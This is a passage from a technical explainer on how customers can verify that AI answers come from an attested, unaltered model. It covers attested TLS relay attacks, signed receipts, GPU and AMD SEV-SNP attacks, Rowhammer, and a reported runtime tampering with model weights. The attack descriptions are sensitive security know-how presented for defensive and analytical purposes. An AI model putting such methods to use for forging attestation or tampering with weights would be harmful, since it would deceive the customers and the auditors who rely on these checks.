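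Chantasantitam and colleagues also used Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to prove that, under their assumptions, a host could not forge or replay the evidence. But their analysis treats the virtual machine and GPU as one trusted unit, so it does not cover a host that assigns the virtual machine a different GPU.

Attested training has the same limit as attested testing. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a method for limiting how much a model reveals about individuals in its training data. Attestation can show that a developer ran a program meant to apply the method, but not that the program applied it correctly.

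### From loaded code to executed code

A program can start with the correct hash and later do something its author never intended. For example, a malicious input may exploit a bug to make the program jump to the wrong instructions. The code in memory stays the same, so hashing it again would not reveal the attack.

*Control-flow attestation* records the path a program takes through its code. A verifier then compares that path with a map of the jumps the program should be able to make. Researchers had developed this for CPUs, and *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) extended it to programs that run on both a CPU and a GPU. Several of the paper's authors work at NVIDIA.

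The CPU part of such a program repeatedly launches small GPU programs, called *kernels*. WarpGuard records where in the CPU program each launch came from, which kernel it started and how many threads it requested. This record could reveal that an attacker replaced one genuine kernel with another. Both kernels would have approved hashes, but only one belongs at that point in the program.

WarpGuard also records the path execution takes inside each kernel. A GPU may run thousands of threads at once, and recording each one separately would produce far too much data. NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, whose active threads execute the same instruction together. WarpGuard therefore needs only one 16-byte record for the whole warp, which cuts the volume of data by a factor of up to 32.

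The researchers tested WarpGuard with a known attack on GPU programs. An oversized input overwrote the address to which a function should return, so the kernel ran a function that added 10 to a number instead of the one that added 1. Both functions belonged to the approved kernel, so a hash check would have passed. WarpGuard detected the attack because its map contained no jump from the end of one function to the start of the other.

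The prototype ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. Recording every block of instructions slowed eight AI models by a factor of 15.5 to 120, while recording only function calls slowed them by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9. With only function calls recorded, the image classifier ResNet-50 still handled 82.1 queries per second, which could be enough for a robot. A provider of large language models would find even a 1.9-fold slowdown expensive.

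WarpGuard would need considerable work before a remote customer could rely on it. The prototype collects the CPU's path but does not check it, and someone has to compare the kernel launches with the rules by hand. It cannot handle kernels generated at runtime, which PyTorch sometimes uses. It stores its records in GPU memory that a compromised kernel might overwrite. It also identifies kernels with FNV-1a, a 64-bit hash that was not designed to stop someone from deliberately creating two kernels with the same hash.

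Even a finished version of WarpGuard would be poorly suited to detecting substituted weights. Lindenmeier and colleagues exclude attacks that change only data on the GPU, and weights are data. Two fine-tuned versions of the same language model can run the same kernels in the same order with different weights, so an operator could swap one for the other without causing any jump outside those allowed in WarpGuard's map.

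## How is a particular answer tied to the attested machine?

A CPU's quote can cover the hash of a model, but it doesn't cover the answers the model later gives. A customer who has checked the quote still needs a reason to believe that a particular answer came from that machine. Developers mainly provide that reason through either an encrypted connection that ends inside the confidential virtual machine or a receipt that the machine signs for each answer.

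Both use a key pair that software creates inside the virtual machine. As in the joint check of CPU and GPU, the quote's report data contains a hash of the public key, and the private key should never leave protected memory.

### An encrypted connection into the machine

Websites encrypt their traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS). Before any data flows, the two sides carry out a *handshake*. In outline, the current version, TLS 1.3, works as follows:

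1. The client sends a random number and a value g^x, and keeps x secret.
2. The server replies with g^y. Each side can now compute the shared secret g^(xy), which an eavesdropper cannot work out from the two values, and derives encryption keys from it.
3. The server sends a certificate containing a public key, and signs the messages so far with the matching private key.
4. Each side confirms that it has seen the same messages, and the client sends its request.

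An ordinary certificate identifies the domain or organisation a server belongs to. *Attested TLS* also gives the client evidence about the server's software. In a common form called RA-TLS, the server puts this evidence in an extra field of the certificate, as Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRA-TLS*.

Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation on confidential data, has used a version of this. Its developers, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe a client that sends a 64-byte nonce n at the start of the handshake. Software in the virtual machine creates a new key pair for that connection and requests a CPU report with the report data

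D = SHA3-512(K || n)

where K is the new public key. The client takes K from the certificate, recomputes D, and checks the report's signature and measurements. If everything matches, it finishes the handshake and sends its data.

jer and extro (2026), in *confidential processing*, describe a journal app that checks more components before sending work to a model in Microsoft's cloud. The app verifies AMD's signature on the CPU report, a fresh statement from the machine's virtual TPM and the GPU's evidence. The reference values are part of the app's open-source release, so the company cannot change them without shipping a visible update. If a check fails, the app sends nothing.

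The prompt has to stay encrypted until it reaches the attested virtual machine. Large services often put a gateway in front of their servers that decrypts TLS traffic and distributes it, and this gateway could read every prompt. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two solutions. The gateway can forward the TLS traffic without decrypting it, or the client can encrypt the prompt a second time with a key that only the virtual machine holds.

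Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp. NCC Group (2025), a security company that spent 115 person-days reviewing the system, lists Oblivious HTTP, RA-TLS and transparency proofs among its components. Oblivious HTTP sends requests through a relay so that the service doesn't see the user's network address. RA-TLS connects the user to an attested machine, and the transparency proofs cover the machine's software images and the prompts that Meta gives the model.

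An attested connection is evidence only to the customer who opened it. Both ends hold the same encryption keys, so the customer could have invented the recorded conversation. An appeals board or a court would need a record that only the machine could have signed.

### A receipt for one answer

Several designs have the machine sign hashes of the model, the prompt and the answer. A receipt that combines their fields would look like this:

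receipt = Sign(tag, n, h_M, h_S, h_P, h_O, G, t)

The machine signs with the private key that matches K, and sends K and its quote along with the receipt.

| Field | Content | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| tag | A label such as "inference" | Passing off a signature made for another purpose |
| n | The customer's nonce | Reusing a receipt from an earlier request |
| h_M | Hash of the weights and any adapter | Claiming that a different model answered |
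| h_S | Hash of the system prompt and sampling settings | Hiding a change in the instructions or settings |
| h_P | Hash of the customer's prompt | Attaching the answer to a different question |
| h_O | Hash of the answer | Altering the answer afterwards |
| G | Hash of the GPU's evidence | Replacing the GPU's evidence later |
| t | Time from a trusted timestamping service | Backdating the answer |

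*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* includes the tag, the nonce and the system prompt. *KNOX* adds the GPU's evidence, and Bicakci adds the timestamp. *KNOX* hashes the weights, input and output together. Separate hashes would let an auditor check the model without seeing a private prompt.

The customer checks the receipt in this order:

1. Verify the quote's signature and compare its measurements with reference values.
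2. Hash K and compare the result with the quote's report data. An operator could otherwise combine a genuine quote with a key of their own.
3. Verify the receipt's signature using K.
4. Check the tag, nonce and timestamp.
5. Compare h_M and h_S with the expected values, and check the GPU's evidence against both G and NVIDIA's reference values.
6. Hash the prompt sent and the answer received, and compare them with h_P and h_O.

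A receipt that passes verification is only as reliable as the server code that produced it, because code that loads the approved weights but generates the answer with different ones would still sign a valid receipt.

In Bicakci's design, the machine signs all of a session's receipts with one key. *Attestable Audits* instead produces a fresh attestation for each answer, which links the model, its audit result, the prompt and the response.

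Hashes of private values hide their contents only when the contents are hard to guess, although *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* states that such hashes reveal nothing. If a model can answer only "approve" or "reject", anyone with the receipt can hash both words and see which hash matches. The machine can prevent this by adding a random value to the text before hashing it and giving that value only to people entitled to check the answer.

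### What a receipt leaves open

A receipt proves something about one recorded answer. It provides no evidence about runs that the operator did not record, on that machine or any other. An operator who promised not to use a model for some purpose could therefore break that promise without producing receipts.

The operator can also choose which receipts to show. If the model's output is somewhat random, an agency using Bicakci's grant-scoring system could score the same application five times and file only the lowest score. All five receipts would be genuine. Numbering the receipts would expose the missing ones, as long as the operator could not reset the counter by restarting the virtual machine.

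A reseller or other company between the customer and the model might also add instructions to a prompt or edit the answer before passing it on. *AEX* (2026) proposes a chain of signed receipts, attached to an ordinary response, that records each of these changes. By design, the scheme relies on trusted issuers and proves only that they signed a particular relation between request and output.

*FlashProve-Next* objects that a signed receipt, like an operator's own logs, comes from the party that might be cheating. This objection matters less when the signing key exists only inside an attested machine whose code outsiders have reviewed, because the operator then cannot sign whatever they like.

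### Seven ways to tie evidence to a connection

The security of an attested connection depends on what the report data contains. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden analysed attestation inside the TLS handshake using ProVerif, a program that searches a formal description of a protocol for attacks. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) reports tests of seven choices of report data. The designs in the table include later changes listed in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF.

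| | Report data contains | Designs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The random number from the client's first TLS message | Meta's Private Processing |
| 2 | A separate attestation nonce | |
| 3 | An "early exporter", a value derived from the client's first message | |
| 4 | The server's public key | |
| 5 | Attestation nonce and early exporter | |
| 6 | Attestation nonce and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification |
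| 7 | Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An earlier IETF draft |

None of the seven prevented relay attacks. The simplest attack works when a nonce is the only protection, and it resembles the earlier relay between servers A and B. An attacker between the customer and the service passes the customer's nonce to a genuine attested machine, then presents that machine's evidence over a connection that ends at the attacker's server. The customer therefore encrypts the prompt for the attacker's server instead of the attested machine.

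Adding the server's public key makes this attack harder, because the attacker must now sign the handshake with the matching private key, which should be inside the protected machine. If the attacker has that key, the attack works again. The security of the joint CPU and GPU check described earlier, with D = H(n, K, R), also depends on K's private key staying secret.

Sardar and colleagues define three levels at which evidence could be tied to a connection:

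- **Level 1:** the shared secret g^(xy).
- **Level 2:** the key that encrypts the client's part of the handshake.
- **Level 3:** the key that encrypts the client's application data, such as a prompt.

Each level implies the ones below it. According to Miladinovic and colleagues, none of the existing implementations reached even level 1. The researchers proposed a change to the server's handshake signature that would reach level 2, but the level 3 key encrypts the customer's data. Both sides derive that key from all the messages up to the end of the server's part of the handshake. One of those messages contains the evidence, so the machine must produce the evidence before the key exists.

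Sardar (2026) notes that the security company Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's design extensively, but without formal methods, and did not find the vulnerability.

### The published vulnerabilities

The researchers first reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025, and CVE-2026-33697 followed in March 2026. The public record, *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks*, covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel machines. Its severity score of 7.5 out of 10 assumes an attacker who already has some local access and can carry out a difficult attack. OpenCVE (2026), which republishes the record, lists measures such as updating firmware but no complete workaround.

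Attacking Contrast, a system for running containers in confidential virtual machines, has different requirements. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) describes an attacker who must be able to intercept network traffic, physically control any one machine of the right type, and extract secrets or forge reports from that machine. Contrast accepted a valid report from any machine, so an attacker could use a single compromised server anywhere in place of a properly guarded one. This flaw, CVE-2026-100835, has a score of 7.4.

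By September 2026, Sardar and colleagues had listed 14 published vulnerability entries, with severity scores starting at 6.3 and the highest given as a range of 9.0 to 10.0. The handshake problem is smaller than this list suggests, because three entries describe the same Cocos AI flaw and some of the most severe concern other mistakes. In one, Cocos AI could accept AMD evidence whose report data was empty. In another, Contrast's policies did not detect every substituted software image. These bugs could defeat attestation completely, but moving attestation to a different point in the connection would not necessarily fix them.

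Sardar and colleagues also compare the 7.5 score with lower scores for attacks on confidential computing hardware, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links. The comparison is limited because some of the hardware attacks, including TEE.fail, have no score, and because a score measures how severe a flaw is under stated assumptions, not how often attackers can meet those assumptions.

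More entries have followed. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) reported a critical origin-validation error in virtual machine software from Privasys, including its GPU version.

### Relayed and forged reports

In a relay attack, a genuine machine signs a true report about itself, and the attacker claims that report describes another machine. In a forgery, the report is false. The attacker has obtained the attestation key or tricked the hardware into signing, as De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) did on Intel machines in *DDRop*.

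Relays and forgeries need different defences. Tying evidence to the connection stops a relay, because the genuine machine will include only values from its own connection. It doesn't stop a forger with a stolen attestation key, who can write any value into the report data. Replacing the stolen key would not stop a relay, because the relay attacker never needed it.

Researchers also describe *diversion* attacks, which send the customer to a machine other than the intended one. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that, under its assumptions, diversion is dangerous only if the attacker can physically tamper with the other machine. The paper's defence is to prove that the attested machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation. Such proof would reassure a customer who trusts the operator's physical security but not its network.

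### How developers responded

Miladinovic and colleagues accept the finding. They point out that an attacker must first break the virtual machine's memory isolation to get the private key, and that Cocos AI creates a new key for every connection. A stolen key would therefore be useful only briefly. They planned to adopt the level 2 repair and then explore attestation after the handshake.

Their defence is reasonable if a key can be lost only through a failure of memory isolation, but a software bug can also leak a key, and some services load the same long-lived key into many machines. Poor randomness might also let someone guess a private key without reading protected memory. Sardar and colleagues cite CVE-2025-62626, a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. Kolga and Albers (2026), from Google Cloud and the company Fr0ntierX,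 also want to reduce the dependence on this key in *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*.

Some press coverage, such as SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), treated the research as a challenge to confidential computing in general. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replies that the flaw is in the protocol, not in the hardware or in remote attestation itself. This is correct, since the formal analysis assumes that the hardware works. But a customer's prompt can still reach an attacker even when the processor works properly.

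Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a different approach. Anjuna's system attests each machine, gives a shared secret only to those that pass, and uses that secret to set up connections between them. This would suit two servers that exchange data regularly. However, the system still has to deliver the secret safely to the machine that passed, which again requires tying the evidence to a connection. Someone who later stole the secret could also impersonate an approved machine.

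### Attesting after the handshake

Sardar and colleagues recommend finishing the TLS handshake before requesting evidence. Both sides can then derive a value e from the connection's final secrets, and the machine can use the report data

D = H(n, e)

in outline. The client computes D with its own copy of e and sends the prompt only if the two match.

An attacker who has stolen the server's private key might open one connection to the customer and another to the genuine machine. The two connections have different secrets and so different values of e. The genuine machine will put only the value from its own connection into a report, so the customer will reject the report and the stolen key no longer helps the attacker.

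The client can't send the prompt until this check finishes, which adds a delay. But the machine can repeat the procedure during a long connection, whereas evidence from the handshake describes only the start of the connection.

Gu, Chen and colleagues built a related repair called TLSLatch. The server attests the origin of its g^y value for the current connection, and software on the client's computer blocks outgoing data until the evidence passes. Existing applications and certificates need no changes. In tests on a confidential virtual machine with a Chinese Hygon processor, 1 KB requests took 56.9 to 65.5 per cent less time than with a design that runs one TLS connection inside another. An attacker with valid service credentials could still succeed if they also controlled a machine that the client's policy accepted and could read the data it received.

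Privasys archived two implementations of attestation inside the handshake in September 2026 and switched to attesting after it. The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its vulnerable prototype in July. Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable in September, although the published flaw in Contrast affects only versions before 1.16.0.

The IETF has not settled the question, and its SEAT working group has received competing drafts. One proposal for attestation during the handshake was withdrawn on 23 July. Its successor calls for attestation both during and after the handshake, while a separate draft, EXPAT, calls for it only afterwards. Sardar and colleagues argue that the successor's extra step adds complexity without a security benefit. Their document is an informational draft that expires in March 2027, and it records their position, not an IETF decision.

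### Checking the answer itself

A receipt is more convincing if somebody can test the answer without relying on the machine that signed it. The simplest test is to run the model again. An auditor who has the weights, the full prompt and the random seed can recompute a sample of answers and compare the results. If a fraction f of the answers came from another model, and each check recognises a substitute, the chance of finding at least one in k random checks is

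1 − (1 − f)^k

If one answer in a hundred has been substituted, checking 300 answers by rerunning them has about a 95 per cent chance of finding a substitution. For a service that gave a million answers, 300 answers are 0.03 per cent of the total. If one in a thousand has been substituted, the chance falls to about 26 per cent.

Receipts help here because they fix the answers before the operator knows which ones the auditor will choose. The comparison needs some tolerance because different hardware can round numbers differently, which can change a word when two choices are almost equally likely. Customers of a secret model cannot make this comparison themselves, so they would need an auditor with access to its weights.

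*SVIP* (2024) lets a customer check for a substituted model without rerunning a large model. The provider returns the answer with some of the model's *hidden states*, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. A separate small model is trained on a task that it should do well only with hidden states from the specified model. If it does badly with the returned ones, the customer suspects a substitution. *SVIP* works with models whose weights are public. The test examines only the hidden states, so the customer also needs a reason to believe that the text came from the same run.

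Mathematical proofs of computation can work with secret weights and don't require trust in the chip maker. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model, then proves that an answer is consistent with it. The main obstacle has been the amount of computation the proofs require. *FlashProve-Next* cites an earlier system, FlashProve, whose proving time per GPU was about 71 to 93 times the time a server with eight H100s took to process the prompt. FlashProve's proofs also covered a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, which can give different results from the model in service.

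*FlashProve-Next* leaves the running model unchanged and proves only random samples of its computation afterwards. For Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, one proof took 450.2 seconds of GPU time and 10.76 seconds of CPU time. The proof was 8 MiB, and a customer's computer could check such a proof in about 10 milliseconds. This faster version lacks a complete proof that it keeps the weights secret.

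Because the check relies on sampling, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or substitute just under half of the generated words, and still pass every time under the default settings. Reducing that tolerance to 10 per cent raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work required by a factor of about 6.6. If a provider sent the whole request to a cheaper model, the false proof would have at most a 2^-40 chance of passing under the default settings.

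Honest providers must also pass. In calibration tests on five models, *FlashProve-Next* wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations. If the blocks were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true error rate of about 1.6 per million blocks. Each proof samples hundreds of blocks, so the tests alone cannot confirm the target of about one false rejection per million answers. That target also relies on mathematical limits on rounding errors.

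A successful proof shows that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, but not which machine performed it. The provider could have run the model on an exposed server and read the prompt, so customers who need privacy would still have to check the machine's attestation.

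## What can a compromised host do without touching the hardware?

A compromised host can always switch a service off. If the GPU is an H100 in confidential computing mode, the host can also observe some of the traffic between the GPU and the confidential virtual machine, and may be able to interfere with it. Flaws in the CPU are more dangerous because the virtual machine's memory holds the keys that protect this traffic, and the customer relies on the CPU's quote to identify the driver that uses those keys.

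A host can be hostile because its operator is dishonest or because an outsider has taken it over. An outsider could get in through the management controller, the small computer that monitors a server. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports finding 18 vulnerabilities in the firmware of such controllers and developing nine working exploits. These controllers can install firmware updates even while the server is off. An attacker could use one to put different firmware on a GPU, but secure boot should reject anything NVIDIA has not signed, and an old signed version would show in the attestation report.

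### What the GPU's firewall hides

A server's CPU reaches a GPU's control registers through a range of addresses called BAR0. Normally an administrator can use these registers to inspect and change the GPU's settings. In confidential computing mode, a firewall in the GPU blocks most of this access.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall on an H100 in a server with AMD processors. They read the whole 16 MB range four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads, first with the mode off and then with it on:

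| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. This is good evidence that the firewall hides most registers from a host trying to read them. The test did not cover writing, and a zero can mean either a hidden register or an address with no register.

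NVIDIA has to leave some registers open so that operators can manage the GPU, but it has not published what the 1,042 fields contain. Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain them and identified one exposed value themselves, a pointer that moves whenever the GPU logs a memory fault. They consider its risk low because faults are rare.

The firewall also keeps the host out of the *compute protected region*, the large part of GPU memory that holds weights and prompts in plaintext. Once a GPU compute engine has used this region, the hardware stops that engine from accessing memory outside the region. Data can leave only through separate copy engines, which encrypt it. Each encrypted channel counts its messages, so a host that resends old data causes an error.

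### Six paths between the CPU and the GPU

Traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU passes through bounce buffers, which the host can read and alter. To see what these buffers expose, Gu and colleagues modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record the traffic, with confidential computing mode on. They found six kinds of path:

| Path | What it carries | What the host can see or change |
|---|---|---|
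| Management commands | Requests from the driver to the GSP, and its replies | Contents encrypted. Queue positions and message headers exposed and alterable |
| Driver memory transfers | Data the driver reads from or writes to GPU memory | Contents encrypted. Timing reveals large transfers |
| Memory faults | Records of invalid memory accesses | Contents encrypted. The host can see when a fault arrives |
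| Unified memory | Commands that manage memory shared by CPU and GPU | One setup queue exposed, with signed commands. Later queues protected |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands that erase freed GPU memory | Commands signed but readable. Completion signals unprotected |
| CUDA | Weights, prompts and GPU programs | Unknown, because the software is closed-source |

The management commands raise the main concern about integrity. The host lacks the key to forge a command, but it can change the pointers that show which queued command comes next. According to Gu and colleagues, this could make the GPU reorder, repeat or skip commands. They describe this as a possible partial loss of integrity. They do not report any case in which reordering changed a program's output, so it remains unclear whether a host could use this weakness to change a model's answer in a useful way.

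The exposed headers also leak information. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of management command from inside the virtual machine, where they could see the contents. A host sees only the headers, but when a command fills more than one slot in the queue, the host can use the number of slots to identify its type with high accuracy.

The timing of driver memory transfers leaks less information. Across 4,394 transfers, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. A host could therefore learn roughly how much data had moved, but not what the data contained.

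Scrubbing has a different weakness. The SEC2 processor checks the signature on each command to erase memory, so the host cannot alter the command. But SEC2 can only decrypt, not encrypt, and it sends its completion signal unprotected. A host might forge that signal to make the driver believe a prompt had been erased when the data was still there. The firewall would still block the host's access to the leftover data. Newer drivers include an unused encryption key for this channel, and Gu and colleagues suspect NVIDIA may use it later.

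The path used by CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs, matters most to a customer because it carries prompts and weights. It is also the path outsiders know least about. Gu and colleagues saw the CUDA software fetch keys for both encryption and signing, which a protected path would need, but they could not confirm that it encrypts everything that needs protection.

Attestation would reveal none of these weaknesses. Gu and colleagues reported them to NVIDIA's security team and recommended encrypting the exposed metadata and hiding the timing differences. Their paper does not include a reply from NVIDIA or name a driver version that fixes the problems, so a relying party cannot use the paper to set a minimum version.

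### Attacks on the CPU's protection

All of these protections depend on the host being unable to break into the confidential virtual machine. A host that could read the virtual machine's memory would find prompts on their way to the GPU and the keys for the encrypted session. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. They cite eight publications on flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP and four on flaws in Intel's TDX.

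In 2026 researchers found several ways to attack SEV-SNP through the Infinity Fabric. AMD builds its server processors from several pieces of silicon, and the fabric carries data between them and routes each memory access. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* attributes the attacks to an interconnect designed for speed that doesn't meet the needs of confidential computing.

SEV-SNP relies on a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. A secure coprocessor sets up this table as the server starts, and the CPU then checks it to keep the hypervisor out of protected pages. The Fabricked attack uses the server's boot firmware, which SEV-SNP treats as untrusted, to change the routes in the processor's internal interconnect so that the coprocessor never sets up the table correctly.

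According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, a malicious cloud host can read and change everything in the virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. The Fabricked attack works on AMD's EPYC server processors, needs only software and succeeded every time. The host can also turn on a debug mode designed to expose a virtual machine, without SEV-SNP detecting the change. A verifier would still receive a valid report with the expected measurements.

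In a related attack on AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, the hypervisor caused the secure coprocessor to switch off the checks on attached devices, which could then read and write the virtual machine's memory. The attack took no more than 25 milliseconds and also made it possible to forge attestation reports. A third attack, Staleus, exploits a different weakness to make the secure coprocessor and the main CPU cores read inconsistent contents from the same memory, according to pipogipo's *Third Interconnect Attack to Break AMD SEV-SNP*.

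These researchers attacked only CPUs, but a forged CPU report also defeats the joint CPU and GPU check described earlier. An operator could run altered software on a server with an exposed GPU, forge the measurements the customer expects and include a GPU report borrowed from a properly protected server. TEE.fail needed physical access for this, but an operator exploiting one of these AMD flaws would not.

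These attacks threaten attested GPUs in servers with vulnerable AMD processors. Hazy Research's chat system, for example, combines an AMD processor with an H100, so its customers would need to know whether the processor's firmware contained the flaw. Servers with Intel processors are not exposed to these particular attacks because the Infinity Fabric is AMD's own design.

### Attacks that leave the report genuine

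A host can also do harm without forging anything. *StackWarp* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's Zen processors that changes the stack pointer inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine. A program uses this value to find its temporary data and the place to continue after finishing a function, so a host that changes it can make correctly measured code behave incorrectly. The CPU's report would be genuine and its hashes would match, because the code has not changed.

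*StackWarp* points out that SEV-SNP is supposed to work even with simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share a processor core. AMD's reports record whether this feature is on. A cautious relying party can require it to be off, though the machine will run somewhat slower.

PowerHooK attacks confidentiality instead. The host makes the processor repeat parts of the victim's work and uses RAPL, a standard software interface, to measure the power consumed. These readings gradually reveal secrets such as bytes of an encryption key. AMD responded that the attack is a new way to exploit vulnerabilities it already knew about, and that SEV-SNP supports a configuration that addresses access to RAPL. A virtual machine's owner can set a policy that prevents it from running where RAPL is available. Customers should therefore check the policy in the CPU's report as well as the measurements,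 because an unsafe setting does not change the software's hash.

Even with perfect encryption, the host could still see when data moves and how much. An attack described in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what such patterns reveal. The attacker had no administrator rights and rented one GPU in a server while a language model ran on another. By timing its own access to the server's main memory, the attacker could estimate the length of the model's answers with a correlation of 0.99 and detect whether the model had refused a request with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.955.

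These tests used workstation and server cards, including the RTX 6000 Ada and RTX PRO 6000. Song and colleagues do not say whether they used confidential computing mode. The attack works when the model constantly moves data to main memory, but it failed against a commonly used serving system whose transfers came in short bursts. A compromised host would have a better view than this attacker because it controls the memory the traffic passes through.

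### How vendors retire vulnerable firmware

Firmware can have a *security version number*, which the vendor raises only for security fixes. AMD's CPU reports contain such numbers for the secure coprocessor's software and the processor's microcode. A relying party sets a minimum and rejects anything lower.

This would be useless if old firmware could claim a new number. AMD therefore derives the key that signs the report from both a secret in the chip and the version numbers. The firmware can use keys for its own version or earlier ones, but not later ones. A chain of hashes can provide this property. In outline, the firmware with version v receives the secret s_v, and

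s_(v−1) = H(s_v)

Firmware version 7 can compute the secret for version 6 by hashing its own secret, but computing the secret for version 8 would require reversing the hash, which nobody has a practical way to do. A host that exploits a flaw in version 7 can therefore forge measurements, but it can't sign them as version 8 or later unless it extracts the chip's underlying secret.

The fix also has to be in a component that the version numbers cover. In Fabricked, the untrusted boot firmware sets the harmful routes. If AMD or a server maker changed only that firmware, a dishonest operator could keep the old copy and the report would not show it. The secure coprocessor therefore has to block or detect the bad routes itself, so that a higher version number shows the machine has the fix.

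NVIDIA can retire a flawed GPU firmware release by revoking its reference manifest. Every GPU running that release then fails attestation if the verifier checks revocation. With Intel's "OutOfDate" status, by contrast, the relying party decides whether to accept the platform.

Retiring a vulnerable version takes time because the chip maker has to write the fix, server makers have to include it in their own updates, and operators have to install it and restart their machines. Suppose the chip maker releases a fix on day 0, the server maker follows on day 60 and the operator finishes updating on day 120. A customer who raises the minimum version on day 0 may lose access for four months, while one who waits until day 120 accepts reports that a malicious host could have forged throughout that period.

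A dishonest operator could deliberately keep a server vulnerable, since the vendor cannot force the operator to install the fix. The operator could then use that server to deceive customers until they stop accepting the vulnerable version.

A receipt signed in January may have passed every check then, but a flaw published in April could mean the host was able to forge it. Anyone who keeps receipts for an appeal or a lawsuit should keep the full CPU and GPU evidence with them, so that an auditor can see which firmware versions were running and judge whether later discoveries make the receipts unreliable.

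### Bit flips in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge. In a *Rowhammer* attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that charge leaks from a neighbouring row and changes a bit there, even if the program has no permission to write to that row. Researchers have used this method on GPUs to damage a model's weights and reduce its accuracy.

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, went further and took control of a GPU's memory. They used an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. Starting with an ordinary program, they changed bits in the tables that decide which memory each program can access. Their program could then read and write the memory of other programs using the same GPU.

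In one test, researchers changed a single branch in the code of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. The accuracy of image and other machine-learning models fell from as much as 80 per cent to zero. The weights were intact, so hashing them again in GPU memory would not have revealed the cause. The researchers also copied a language model's weights and stole cryptographic keys.

GPUBreach then used the compromised GPU to gain administrator rights over the whole server. It corrupted data that NVIDIA's driver on the CPU trusted, even though the server's usual protection against misbehaving devices was on. An ordinary user can therefore use the attack to gain the powers of a hostile host, as well as to attack other users of the GPU.

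Lin and colleagues turned off error-correcting code (ECC), which uses extra bits to detect and repair small memory errors. Two cloud providers also offered A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC disabled by default. Earlier tests found that enabling it on such cards could slow programs by up to 10 per cent and use 6 per cent of the memory.

Enabling ECC no longer fully protects these cards from Rowhammer attacks. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* reported that the GPUThor attack defeats ECC on NVIDIA's GDDR6 workstation GPUs. GPUThor's developers also gained administrator rights on a server with an A6000.

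Neither attack broke an attested GPU. The A6000 is older than the H100 and has no confidential computing mode, so it had no protected session to break and no confidential computing report that could mislead a verifier. Large data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use a different type of memory, HBM, and Lin and colleagues state that nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on server GPUs with HBM2 or HBM3.

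Newer GPUs may still be vulnerable. NVIDIA's security notice suggests that Rowhammer may affect several generations, including Hopper and Blackwell. Some cards with confidential computing also use GDDR memory. The RTX PRO 6000 that Yin and Wang tested has GDDR7, one generation newer than the memory in these attacks. If someone flipped bits in a protected GPU's memory, the GPU's attestation report would probably stay the same, because the report covers neither programs nor weights.

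An attacker would also need a way to run a program on the protected GPU. This is difficult when one confidential virtual machine has the whole GPU, since the host cannot simply start another program on it. Administrator rights over the host help little, because confidential computing is designed for a hostile host.

Lin and colleagues reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025, and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice, and Google paid a $600 reward.

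### Changing a model while it runs

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium, in partnership with NVIDIA, demonstrated that an attacker who compromises AI infrastructure can change a model's answers. Garland (2026) warns in Eclypsium's announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, that traditional security tools may not detect such a change.

*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that researchers remotely altered a model's weights. One altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. The attack took less than a minute, and users had no sign of it.

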